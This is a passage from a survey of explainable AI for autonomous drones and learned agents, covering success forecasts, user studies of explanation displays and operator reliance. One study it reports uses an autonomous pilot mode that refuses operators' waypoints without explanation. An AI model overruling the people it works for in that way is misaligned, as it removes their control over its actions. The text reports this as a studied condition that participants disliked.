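Passing that test doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose the drone delivers successfully on all of 90 clear days and on half of 10 foggy ones. A display that shows "95%" every morning is right on average, since 95 of the 100 flights succeed, but it gives the operator no reason to keep the drone at home in fog. A display that shows 100% on clear days and 50% on foggy ones is also right on average, and it would change the operator's decision.

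Rollouts take time, so a system in flight may need a faster method. An engineer can train a second network on the results of past rollouts to predict success from the current readings. This network can also make mistakes, particularly in situations those rollouts did not cover.

### Assumptions behind each forecast

The four forecasts rely on different assumptions, and an operator who knows them can tell which ones to doubt when something changes.

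| Forecast | What it assumes about the simulator | Other aircraft | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | nothing, if the software runs the policy on the present readings | only what the readings already show | matters only if the policy is random or the readings are noisy |
| Path | accurate for the next few minutes | must predict their movements | one line hides the alternatives |
| Outcome favoured by the learned values | none now, but the values reflect the one used in training | as they behaved in training | mixes all futures into an average |
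| Chance of success | accurate until the end of the mission, including rare faults | must predict how they react to the drone | needs many runs |

Other aircraft are especially hard to predict because they respond to what the drone does. A simulator in which the helicopter always gives way will overestimate the chance of success if real pilots expect the drone to move first.

A display should show uncertainty in a form that matches the forecast. Displays commonly draw a projected path as a single line, which suggests that the drone has only one possible future. If 70 of 100 rollouts go through the valley and 30 go around the north end of the ridge, the display should draw both routes and label them "70 of 100" and "30 of 100". For the chance of success, "95 of 100 simulated flights" is better than "95%" because it reminds the operator that the flights were simulated.

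Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding intervals with conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors of earlier predictions. If nine out of ten earlier forecasts of arrival time were within three minutes of the truth, the next forecast gets a margin of three minutes. The technique's mathematical guarantee holds only if the new flight is like the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover flights in the first snow of the winter.

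A display that shows every forecast all the time would be hard to use. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an estimate of how an observer interprets its intention. The agent can then either behave in a way the observer will interpret correctly or explain itself when its behaviour would otherwise mislead. For the ridge drone, the first option could mean taking the crest route because the operator expects it, and losing 15 more aircraft in every 100 flights. Explaining the left turn in advance is better here. Where two routes are almost equally good, the drone could fly the expected one, and the operator would not need to read an explanation.

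### Retraining and unfamiliar conditions

When engineers retrain a controller to correct faults, most of the explanation material goes out of date. The next action is easy to update because the software only has to run the new policy, but the engineers must repeat the rollouts, choose new clips and retrain any success predictor. A belief map has to come from the new training run. Yau and colleagues stress that their explanations apply to a single trained policy and are not guaranteed to carry over even to an agent trained in a similar way.

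The operator's expectations will also be out of date. Suppose the old drone turned away from ridges at headwinds above 8 m/s and the new one climbs until the wind reaches 11 m/s. An operator with a year's experience of the old drone will expect the new one to turn away at 9 m/s, but it will climb. A higher overall success rate would not reveal this change. An engineer could run both versions on the same 1,000 recorded missions and show the operator the missions where the routes differ, starting with those where the new version does worse.

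Conditions outside the training range are more dangerous because the forecasts can fail together with the controller. If neither the policy's training nor the simulator included ice on the rotors, the drone will fly badly in ice while the display continues to show 95%. Software can compare each reading with its range in training and withdraw the forecast when a reading falls outside that range. But this check would miss a high ridge in calm air if ridges and calm air were both common in training but never occurred together. The software therefore also needs to check combinations of readings, for example by measuring the distance to the most similar training flight. When no training flight is similar, displaying "no comparable flights" would mislead the operator less than a percentage would.

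The software can also check the rollouts against the actual flight. Suppose that in the rollouts the drone had between 30% and 33% charge left after two minutes, and the real drone has 27%. Something differs from the simulation, perhaps ice or an ageing battery, and the software should warn the operator while there is still enough charge to turn back. It should not simply run new rollouts from 27%, because a simulator that underestimated power use in the first two minutes would probably underestimate the rest.

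## Controlled experiments on whether people understand explained agents

A warning that a drone's battery is draining too fast helps only if the operator understands it well enough to call the drone back. Researchers test such understanding by giving an explanation to one group of people but not to another, then comparing what the two groups can do. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers count as understanding.

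### What a test can measure

DARPA's programme used a model of explanation from psychologists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. As Gunning and Aha describe it, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system. That mental model affects how well the user does a task, and the whole experience affects how much the user trusts the system. Researchers can measure every stage.

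| Measure | What researchers record | Example at the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality | whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | the sentence names the headwind, which is the true cause |
| Satisfaction | users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is | the operator rates the sentence 6 out of 7 |
| Mental model | whether users can account for decisions, name weaknesses and predict actions | the operator predicts the turn at the next ridge |
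| Task performance | whether users make better decisions | more of the operator's drones deliver |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | whether users accept good choices and override bad ones | the operator accepts the valley route on a clear day and cancels it in fog |

DARPA also gave extra credit to systems that helped users find and correct errors. Its evaluation plan had two conditions without explanations. In one, people used the new system with its explanations switched off, and in the other they used the best ordinary system available. The second comparison matters because a team that rebuilt its controller to make it explainable may have lost some performance.

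An explanation can satisfy operators without helping them understand the agent, so satisfaction ratings alone are not enough to measure understanding, though they take only seconds to collect. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) quotes a hypothesis by Hoffman and colleagues that good and satisfying explanations lead to good mental models. This could easily fail. For example, if a drone responds only to wind, the explanation "The ridge blocked the way" would satisfy most operators but give them a worse mental model than no explanation. Task performance can also improve without any understanding if the operator simply does whatever the display recommends.

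Explanations can increase an operator's trust while making their reliance less appropriate. Suppose the drone proposes a good route on 80 of 100 missions and a bad one on the other 20. Without explanations, the operator accepts 76 of the good routes and rejects 10 of the bad ones, for 86 correct decisions. With fluent explanations, the operator accepts all 80 good routes but rejects only 4 bad ones, for 84 correct decisions. The operator now accepts 96 routes instead of 86 and would probably report more trust, but the drone flies 16 bad routes instead of 10.

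### Why prediction scores need a baseline

Asking people to predict what an agent will do is the most direct test of their mental model, but the raw score can be misleading. If the drone flies straight in 80 of 100 ten-second steps, a person who always answers "it will continue" scores 80% without learning anything about when it turns.

| Predictor | Straight steps predicted (of 80) | Turns predicted (of 20) | Total correct |
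|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "it will continue" | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Knows roughly when the drone turns | 70 | 15 | 85 |

The totals differ by only 5 points, although the second person foresees three quarters of the turns. One correction measures how much of the possible improvement over the baseline a person achieved:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $p$ is the person's score and $b$ is the score of the best strategy that requires no understanding. The first person's skill is 0 and the second's is $(0.85 - 0.80)/0.20 = 0.25$. Another correction averages the success rates for straight steps and turns, which gives the first person 50% and the second about 81%. Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing test moments of which half are turns.

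Experiments on whether people understand explained agents need a comparison group that sees the same flights without explanations, because people also learn from watching. The format of the questions can affect scores too. Anderson and colleagues point out that participants in an earlier StarCraft II study by Madumal and colleagues chose from a short list of possible actions, and a shorter list makes a lucky guess more likely.

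*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) shows why results need to be compared with a baseline. Participants watched clips of a Pac-Man agent and judged whether a saliency map of the game's objects belonged to each clip. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. Accuracy improved, but guessing would give about 50% if half of the maps matched. Someone who can match a map to a clip may still be unable to predict what the agent will do next. In one of the prediction examples, 60% of the people with maps expected Pac-Man to keep going down towards the pellets. People without maps might well have said the same, since continuing in the same direction is the obvious guess.

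### A tank with four targets

Anderson and colleagues, at Oregon State University, built a game small enough for every participant to judge the same decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant contains a target, and the agent must attack one of the four targets. Targets may be forts, towns, cities or other tanks, and each is either a friend or an enemy. The agent gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when it or its friends do. Once it destroys a target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. On the first map in the study, it destroyed an enemy fort for 121 points.

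The agent had learned from 30,000 games, with six separate parts to its reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Four groups of 30 to 32 people watched it make 14 decisions:

- The control group saw only the map, the agent's action and the score.
- The saliency group also saw five heat maps for the chosen action. To make them, the software altered one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and brightened the object according to how much the agent's value changed.
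- The rewards group saw bars for the six parts of the expected reward, for each of the four possible attacks.
- The combined group saw the bars and the heat maps.

All 124 participants were students who were not majoring in computer science and had taken no AI course, though 97 had played at least ten hours of strategy games. After a 20-minute tutorial, they saw the map for each decision, clicked on the target they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's choice and its explanation. Explanations could therefore help participants predict a choice only through what they had learned from earlier decisions, as in COGLE's study of two drones.

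### Describing the agent

At the end of the session, participants wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these out of 100, with 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large and healthy targets. Participants gained a few more points for finer observations and lost some for misconceptions.

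The combined group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published analysis implies an average gap of about 23 points, which is large for a two-hour session. Neither bars nor heat maps alone produced a significant gain over the control group. These results don't show that the combined display was better than bars alone, because two groups with similar averages can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference. The same comparison for heat maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

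Some of the gain may come from participants repeating what the display represented. The tutorial described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and one of the four ideas was that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. That difference alone adds about 10 points to the average of those who saw them.

The bars seem to have helped people notice a subtler pattern in the agent's values, and this result is harder to dismiss. The values contained large penalties for harming friends, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent hardly ever attacked a friend unless it had no other choice. The penalties came from the training algorithm, SARSA, which estimates values for the agent as it behaves during training, when it still picks some actions at random. Some of those random shots hit friends, and the penalties stayed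 in the values after the random shots stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Only eight people noticed it, and all eight had seen the bars. The heat maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 people who noticed this had seen them.

### Predicting the agent

Each of the four groups, including the one without explanations, predicted the agent's choices most accurately at several decisions, so no display was best throughout. No group's predictions improved over the session.

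| Decisions | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | mostly obvious choices, such as a map with a single enemy | at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly |
| 4 and 7 | an enemy tank threatened a friend, but other enemies were present | every group scored 25% or less, and those with bars did best |
| 10 and 12 | the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | every group scored 25% or less |
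| 6, 9 and 11 | several plausible targets | the combined group did worst and the control group did best |

Anderson and colleagues compare these scores with 25%, the expected score from clicking at random. This baseline is too low for many of the maps. The first map had two friends and two enemies, so a person who knew only that the agent attacks enemies had a 50% chance. Scores below 25% are informative, because a group can do worse than chance only if many of its members share a wrong idea.

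In the tank decisions, people wrongly expected the agent to rescue its friend, often saying that one should. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack. None of the six bars represented damage to tanks, a clue for attentive readers. At decision 4, 19 people predicted correctly, roughly 21% of those who had seen the bars (about 13 people) and 10% of those who had not. The clue may have helped, but most people who had it still expected a rescue.

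The bars also changed how people predicted the agent's actions. Participants who had seen the bars often predicted the next explanation first and worked back to the action, for instance by reasoning that a certain attack would have the tallest bar. They did this at more than three of the 14 decisions on average, compared with one for the saliency group. The rewards group also referred to the current map less often than the other groups. An operator at the ridge could likewise try to imagine the next chart when the terrain on the screen would be a better guide.

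Decision 6 shows that a participant could describe the agent's general behavior correctly and still mispredict a particular decision, or the reverse. The agent generally prefers healthy targets, but this decision was an exception. One participant in the control group predicted the attack correctly "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects", reasoning that the scoring scheme would have marked as a misconception in a final description. A participant in the combined group wrote that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which the scheme rewards, but predicted the wrong quadrant.

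### The cost of the combined display

The combined display had 24 bars, each with five heat maps behind it. One member of the group called it "confusing all around". On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only heat maps.

Anderson and colleagues also asked whether the two explanations together were more of a burden than the sum of their separate burdens. If $\mu_C$, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_R$ are the average time pressure reported by the control, saliency and rewards groups, simple addition predicts

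$$\hat{\mu}_E = \mu_C + (\mu_S - \mu_C) + (\mu_R - \mu_C) = \mu_S + \mu_R - \mu_C$$

for the combined group. That group reported significantly more than this. However, its members could open four rows of heat maps, whereas the saliency group had one, so they didn't receive exactly the two displays that the sum assumes.

The researchers think that this overload explains why the combined group did worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11. The participants' comments and timings fit this explanation, but the scores are weak evidence for it. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last about three or four times even if the displays made no difference. At any single decision, two groups of 30 have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The fuller display was tiring and didn't reliably improve prediction, but it is less certain that it made prediction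 worse.

### An agent that looks ahead

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the Oregon State team's next steps. The team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent mental model because the agent had no coherent model to convey. The agent scored every attack but did not predict what the next map or the next few moves would look like.

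They therefore built a second agent for a new game, a tug-of-war made with StarCraft II's editor, in which two AI players buy units every 30 seconds. This agent is model-based, meaning that it has learned to predict the next state of the game. At each decision it does the following:

1. It ranks the possible purchases and drops the less promising ones.
2. It predicts the state that would follow each remaining purchase and each likely reply, which produces a branching tree of possible futures.
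3. It estimates the value of the states at the ends of the branches and picks the purchase that leads to the best outcome.

The tree is the calculation that produced the decision, so showing it avoids the main risk of a surrogate. A tree for the ridge drone would show the valley and the crest as two branches, with the predicted battery charge at each point. But the values at the ends of the branches still come from a learned function whose outputs are unexplained, and the predictions along the branches can be wrong.

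In a study with 22 students, half saw the full tree and half saw a version cut down to a single step, like the output of an agent that doesn't look ahead. The researchers counted remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation.

| Type of remark | Single step | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

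Dodge and colleagues call this encouraging, which seems about right. Ten of the 11 people with the full tree made at least one such remark, compared with five of the other 11, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the full tree also gave people more to talk about. Remarks counted even if they were incorrect, and the category for flaws included remarks that the explanation was confusing. The study therefore leaves the original suspicion open. A fairer test would give both groups the same amount of material and then ask them to predict what the agent will do.

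### A review with fixed questions

While watching these participants, the team noticed that people had to work out how to study the agent as well as how it behaved. They borrowed a solution from the US Army, whose units have held structured reviews after exercises since the 1970s. The version for AI systems has seven steps:

1. A facilitator describes the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
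3. Before each decision under review, they establish what should happen.
4. The assessor, who is the person judging the agent, describes what did happen.
5. The assessor says why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what to learn from that decision.
7. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

An early trial with 11 people used drawings and index cards and paused at every third decision. When asked what should happen next, participants mostly talked about what the agent could do, and when asked what they would change, they mostly talked about how to make it do better.

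The team then ran a controlled comparison with experienced strategy-game players who had no background in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations and looked for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review steps. Those who followed the steps filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the rest. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports described real ones. People who file twice as many reports would find more flaws even by guessing, so the reports' higher accuracy is the more persuasive result.

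This experiment is some of the best evidence that people can learn to find a learned agent's weaknesses. It is evidence for the review process, though, because both groups had the explanations. A third group that followed the same steps without explanations would have shown how much the explanations contributed. The researchers also didn't separately test the step of predicting the agent's action before seeing it, which they considered important for keeping people engaged.

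A drone operator could easily adopt these steps. Before watching the replay of the ridge flight, the operator would write down a prediction, "straight on, over the crest". The operator would then watch the drone turn left, read the explanation and write a rule for the next ridge. The rule would give engineers evidence of how the operator understood the explanation, and they could check it against the controller in the simulator.

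### Results across DARPA's programme

DARPA's programme aimed to enable users "to better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted by Clancey in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*). About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, according to slides on the National Academies website. That is a large number, but it combines experiments by 11 teams on problems as different as answering questions about pictures and flying drones.

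The slides list these lessons, among others:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them.
- Explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for help to matter.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
- Measures can change over time.

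The Oregon State results fit the points about difficulty and effort fairly well. Most people needed no explanation for the easy decisions, and the combined display took a lot of effort to understand. An operator who can override the AI most needs help when it is wrong, but the lesson about this is reported without a figure. In the tank game, only eight of 124 people described the fault in the agent's values, so an explanation that contains evidence of an error may still leave most readers unaware of it.

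Users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that they understand an agent, trust it sensibly or can manage it. Experiments that record both users' feelings and their test results often find a mismatch between the two, as Zhang and colleagues and Admoni and colleagues did with text written by language models. Anderson and colleagues contrast their own tests with a robot study that measured whether people felt they understood the robot's objective, using a yes-or-no question.

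*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared a wider range of methods in one experiment with 286 people, including decision trees, probability scores, plain-language explanations, similar past cases and no explanation. It measured both objective and subjective effects and highlighted the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, such as "With a headwind below 8 m/s, the drone would have flown straight on." This could plausibly help because it gives the operator a boundary to apply at the next ridge. The paper also criticizes the lack of a standard measure or protocol in the field, which leaves researchers to rely on their own intuition. This makes it difficult to compare its result with those from Oregon State or COGLE.

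### From students to trained operators

Most of these participants were students or members of the public in sessions of two hours or less. Such experiments work well for comparing displays because researchers can recruit enough people and assign them to groups at random. They can also show that a display is hard to read without training, but they can't show how people would use it after long experience. After a month, a drone operator might find 24 bars manageable or might stop looking at them.

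Background knowledge may affect how much explanations help. In the tank game, experience with strategy games correlated with better descriptions among people who had seen no explanation (0.44), but not among those who had seen reward bars (about zero or slightly negative). The bars may have supplied what experienced players already knew, in which case trained operators would gain less from them than students did. This interpretation is tentative because the groups were small and experience had almost no relation to prediction in any of them.

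Expertise also brings expectations, and expectations misled the students about the tanks. A pilot who has always kept a fuel reserve may assume that the drone does too. Explanations for operators may therefore need to correct assumptions that come from professional habits, and an experiment on students, who don't have those habits, can't identify which assumptions need correcting.

The students also had little at stake. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, which first reported the experiment, each participant received $20. They lost nothing if a prediction was wrong. An operator who can lose an aircraft may read an explanation more carefully, or may have no time to read it. The students also could not overrule the agent, so the study could not measure how much they relied on it.

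Short sessions are especially poor at testing how people deal with rare failures. If a drone fails on one flight in 20, a person who watches 14 flights has about a 49% chance of seeing no failure. Researchers can add failures, but people who see three crashes in an hour will be more alert than an operator on an ordinary working day.

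## Evidence from drone operators, pilots and air traffic controllers

Operators have to divide their attention between an explanation and their maps, radio calls and other aircraft. Experiments built around aviation tasks reproduce some of these demands, and a few recruited air traffic controllers or people who work with unmanned vehicles. Most of the experiments used automation that engineers had programmed by hand, so somebody already knew why it acted as it did, which may not be true of a learned controller.

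### Three levels of transparency

Mica Endsley's widely used account divides situation awareness into three stages: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, used these stages to sort the information an autonomous agent should give its operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) set out the resulting levels. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

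| Level | Information | At the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | current state, goals and plans | "Turning left. 35% charge, 6 km to the drop point." |
| 2 | reasoning and the constraints behind it | "The climb into the headwind would use too much charge." |
| 3 | projected future states, likelihood of success, uncertainty | "Arrival in 12 minutes. 95 of 100 simulated flights end in a delivery." |

Endsley's stages build on one another, but the levels of the transparency model are independent, so a display can give a forecast without giving a reason. The model specifies what kinds of information to provide, but not how to obtain that information or check that it is true.

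When a system gives its reason, the operator can also correct it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues imagine a plan that respects three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. If a display shows that the planner has ruled out the valley because of fog, an operator who has just heard that the fog has lifted can tell the planner to ignore it. Without the reason, the operator may not notice that the plan is poor. The 2018 version of the model therefore adds communication from the person to the agent, which would let the operator make some of the corrections that a one-way display doesn't allow.

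### Whether transparency adds to the workload

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to act as an operator commanding several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

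These errors make the experiment a useful test of reliance, because a participant who always accepted the first plan would have been right on 15 of 24 missions. To do better, participants had to overrule the agent at the right times. Performance, trust and usability ratings all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. But the agent's mistakes came from information it lacked, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice a fault in its reasoning.

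Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues contrast this result with an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets with an automated aid. However, the information also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

A third experiment, described in the same review, used a simulated robotic mule, a small ground vehicle that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot chose its actions by weighing competing goals, such as completing the mission and staying able to pursue later ones. Participants watched a virtual scene for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each person used four versions of the display. The simplest showed only level 1, the next added the robot's main motive, and another added forecasts of its resource use and arrival time. The fullest version also marked uncertain information.

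People understood the robot's reasoning better when they had the forecasts as well as the motive. They also predicted its future state better than with either simpler display, and trusted it more. Workload did not differ between displays, and marking uncertainty brought no further benefit. The choice of display had modest effects, accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension and 10% in trust.

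The improvement in prediction is less impressive than it seems because the fuller display stated the robot's expected resource use and arrival time, so participants may have remembered an answer they had read. An operator at the next ridge with no forecast on the screen would have to work out the answer.

According to Chen, Barnes and colleagues, the experiments with the robotic mule and with IMPACT, a project on managing several vehicles, consistently showed better performance when agents were more transparent. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) cites later experiments on multi-vehicle missions that also found better understanding and performance. The case for showing plans, reasons and forecasts together is fairly strong when the information is correct. It is weaker on workload, because any increase seems to depend on the task and the design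 of the display.

### Explanations from several drones at once

Someone supervising four drones may receive several explanations within a few seconds. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this problem using DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches. Each drone follows a state machine, a set of modes such as "searching" and "tracking" with written rules for switching between them. Trained vision models recognise people and bad weather, but no learned policy flies the aircraft. Part of the route planning was mocked up. Participants watched recordings of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long.

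In a first trial, 26 students from a course on drone software reviewed the display, and 83% failed to understand or check all the events that occurred at the same time. The researchers then put a short label beside each drone on the map, showing what it had detected and how it was responding. A larger box with the reason, the changes in flight and some video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence was low.

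In the main study, 78 crowd workers without drone experience each watched one of five missions, and seven people with one to five years of drone experience watched all five. In two of the missions, one drone reported mist while another reported a person.

| Crowd workers' results | Short labels | Detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of both events and the drones' responses | 64% | 48% |
| Median workload score | 86 | 84.5 |

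Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations of several drones reduced situation awareness. The participants' most common complaint, that things happened too fast, supports this. The percentages are weaker evidence. If the 78 workers were spread evenly over the five missions, each figure comes from about 16 people, and a 16-point gap is only two or three of them. Shorter text did not lower the reported workload. Missions with a single event scored 66 and 72.5, so the number of things happening at once probably mattered more than the length of the explanations.

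Filtering by confidence also hides the evidence when a drone is confidently wrong. In the mission with short labels, there was no mist, but the system treated the drone as confident and left out the detailed box. Only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the mistake.

People believed false reports elsewhere too. When a drone tracked an object it had mistaken for a person, five of the seven experienced participants believed a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang take this as a sign that explanations worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. But every participant received explanations, so the study cannot show what they would have believed without them. Many crowd workers also struggled to recognise objects in that mission's video.

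Requests for help worked better. One drone reported a failed return to base and requested manual control, with a blinking icon beside the message. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the request and said they would take over. They knew from the message what to do and did not first have to check a theory about the drone's reasoning.

### How many reasons to give

A system can shorten an explanation by giving fewer reasons or less detail about each. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, compared these two approaches for autonomous underwater vehicles, which often have poor communication links with their operators. The 21 participants all worked in software for such vehicles, as operators, developers or engineers. They watched videos of missions in which an operator typed questions into a chat window.

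To write the answers, the researchers had an expert watch missions and say aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did. They turned these comments into a decision tree. When the operator in the video asks "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?", the software checks the tree against the mission's status, finds the possible reasons and gives each a confidence level. It words its answers using templates because customers in the military and the energy industry prefer predictable phrasing.

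| Style | Example | Rated gain in understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, little detail | "a GPS fix" or "transit to safe depth" | 5.86 |
| Several reasons, full detail | the same reasons, with the purpose of the fix and the depth | 5.31 |
| One reason, full detail | only the likeliest reason, with its purpose | 5.00 |

Giving several possible reasons helps when the likeliest one changes as more data arrives. This happened in one video, where the version with one reason began with an explanation that the system later replaced. The versions with several reasons had listed the alternatives from the start.

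These ratings record whether the professionals felt they understood more, but nobody asked them to predict the vehicle's next move. The statistics also make the result look more certain than it is. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report a test statistic of 17.8 for the overall rating. With 21 independent scores, a value that high would require the three groups' scores to barely overlap, but the reported averages and spreads imply that they overlapped a good deal. The analysis therefore seems to have counted each person's answers to several videos as though they came from different people.

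An expert can narrate any kind of autonomy, including a deep network, and the researchers present this as a strength. But the expert can only guess why a network acts as it does, and attaching a confidence level to the expert's tree doesn't correct an error in it.

### What controllers and drone experts want to see

Air traffic controllers may eventually share the work of keeping aircraft safely apart with automated systems that route drones near airports. Zou and Borst, at Delft University of Technology, asked 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone experts what they would want such a system to show. The automation was a conventional path planner, which searches a grid for the fastest route without conflicts. Participants answered a questionnaire about imagined situations near Rotterdam The Hague Airport and looked at drawings of possible displays, but did not manage any traffic.

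The questionnaire covered 20 pieces of information. Some were about the operation, such as the new route, its purpose and the predicted distance between aircraft. Others were about the algorithm, such as its grid, the routes it had explored and their costs. Both groups found the operational information significantly more useful. One controller wanted to know the reason for a route and its disadvantages, but saw no use in knowing how the algorithm had found it.

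Interest in the algorithm rose when the imagined system failed to find a route, and fell when many drones were in the air. If the system failed in heavy traffic, an operator would want nearly all the information but have very little time to read it. Zou and Borst suggest making deeper information available on demand and training people to find it quickly. More than a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's inner workings.

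Drone experts and controllers also disagreed about some of the vocabulary. Drone experts liked to see the probability that aircraft would come too close, but one controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability". Controllers cared more about where the aircraft would come closest and how far apart they would be. When participants sorted the 20 items, the controllers grouped the minimum safe distance with the predicted outcomes, while the drone experts grouped it with constraints such as battery range. An explanation that cites "95 of 100 simulated flights" might therefore suit a drone operator, but a controller might still want the location and distance of the closest approach.

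Participants gave wind low ratings compared with the other constraints. Zou and Borst suggest that participants would find it more useful to see how wind affects the drone, for instance through a display of areas it can't safely enter. One of their drawings shows the space a drone can still reach with its remaining charge. At the ridge, showing that a route leaves this space would convey "too far into the wind" without a sentence.

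These preferences may change once people use a display. Over half of the participants expected transparency to add little to their workload, but they had not yet read a display while separating aircraft.

Earlier European projects consulted controllers about AI that proposes solutions to traffic conflicts. According to Zou and Borst, controllers in the ARTIMATION project preferred a display that showed only the solution over one with a heat map of explored routes or a step-by-step story, mainly because of time pressure. They thought that explanations would be more useful in training, and that in daily work explanations should stay hidden until someone asks for them.

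The MAHALO project compared two ways of making advice acceptable to air traffic controllers. One was transparency, which meant revealing more about a solution by adding a diagram of the available speeds and headings and then a written explanation. The other was personalisation, which meant adapting the solution to each controller's style. Controllers accepted personalised advice more readily than transparent advice. Zou and Borst report that greater personalisation may reduce the need for transparency.

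This is plausible, since a controller needs no explanation for a turn they would have ordered themselves. But a controller can accept advice without understanding the system. One who receives advice in their own style learns little about what the system will do in situations they have never handled, and is unlikely to notice if it has copied one of their bad habits. Personalisation may also reduce performance, as it would if the ridge drone took the crest route to suit its operator.

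People want control over an autonomous system as well as reasons for what it does. In *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 27 people in a flight simulator as intelligence analysts on a surveillance aircraft with an autonomous pilot. The group was not balanced for flying experience. The pilot followed set search patterns and had four modes. Participants disliked the mode in which it could refuse their waypoints without explanation, and clearly preferred one in which they kept authority over navigation while the pilot helped them avoid enemy weapons.

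The participants complained about the missing explanations, but the experiment had no mode in which the pilot refused a waypoint and gave its reason. They may have objected mainly to being overruled, so an explanation might not have satisfied them.

### A conversation or a dashboard

If operators want information on demand, a chat program could let them ask for it in ordinary words. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this with a learned classifier that detects cyberattacks on drones from their sensor and network data. The classifier doesn't fly the drones, so the experiment concerns explanations of alerts, not manoeuvres.

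The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but they were not necessarily drone operators. The researchers divided them into three equal groups. One group saw only the detector's verdicts. Another could consult a dashboard showing which features had influenced a verdict, what would have changed it, and how it responded to altered inputs. The third could question a language model that used the same methods as the dashboard and described the results in prose. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts. The detector had classified 14 correctly and six wrongly, and its stated confidence did not indicate which ones were wrong.

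| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but a person who accepted every verdict from the detector would have scored 70%. Measured against that baseline, the dashboard group achieved about 13% of the possible improvement and the conversation group about 3%. Most of the benefit came from agreeing more often with the detector, which was usually right.

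The third row is more worrying, because people who had judged an alert correctly on their own usually abandoned their answer after a conversation about a wrong verdict. They also rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard, 4.10 against 3.90. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the advice easier to accept and the uncertainty harder to see. The statistical tests compare all three groups together, so they do not establish that conversation was worse than the dashboard. With 19 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap between 29% and 11% could be due to chance, though the fall from 57% is much clearer.

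The participants were auditing past incidents, so they could examine the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and verify before they decide. For example, an operator could write down a verdict before reading the explanation, much as assessors in the Oregon State reviews said what an agent should do before they saw its choice.

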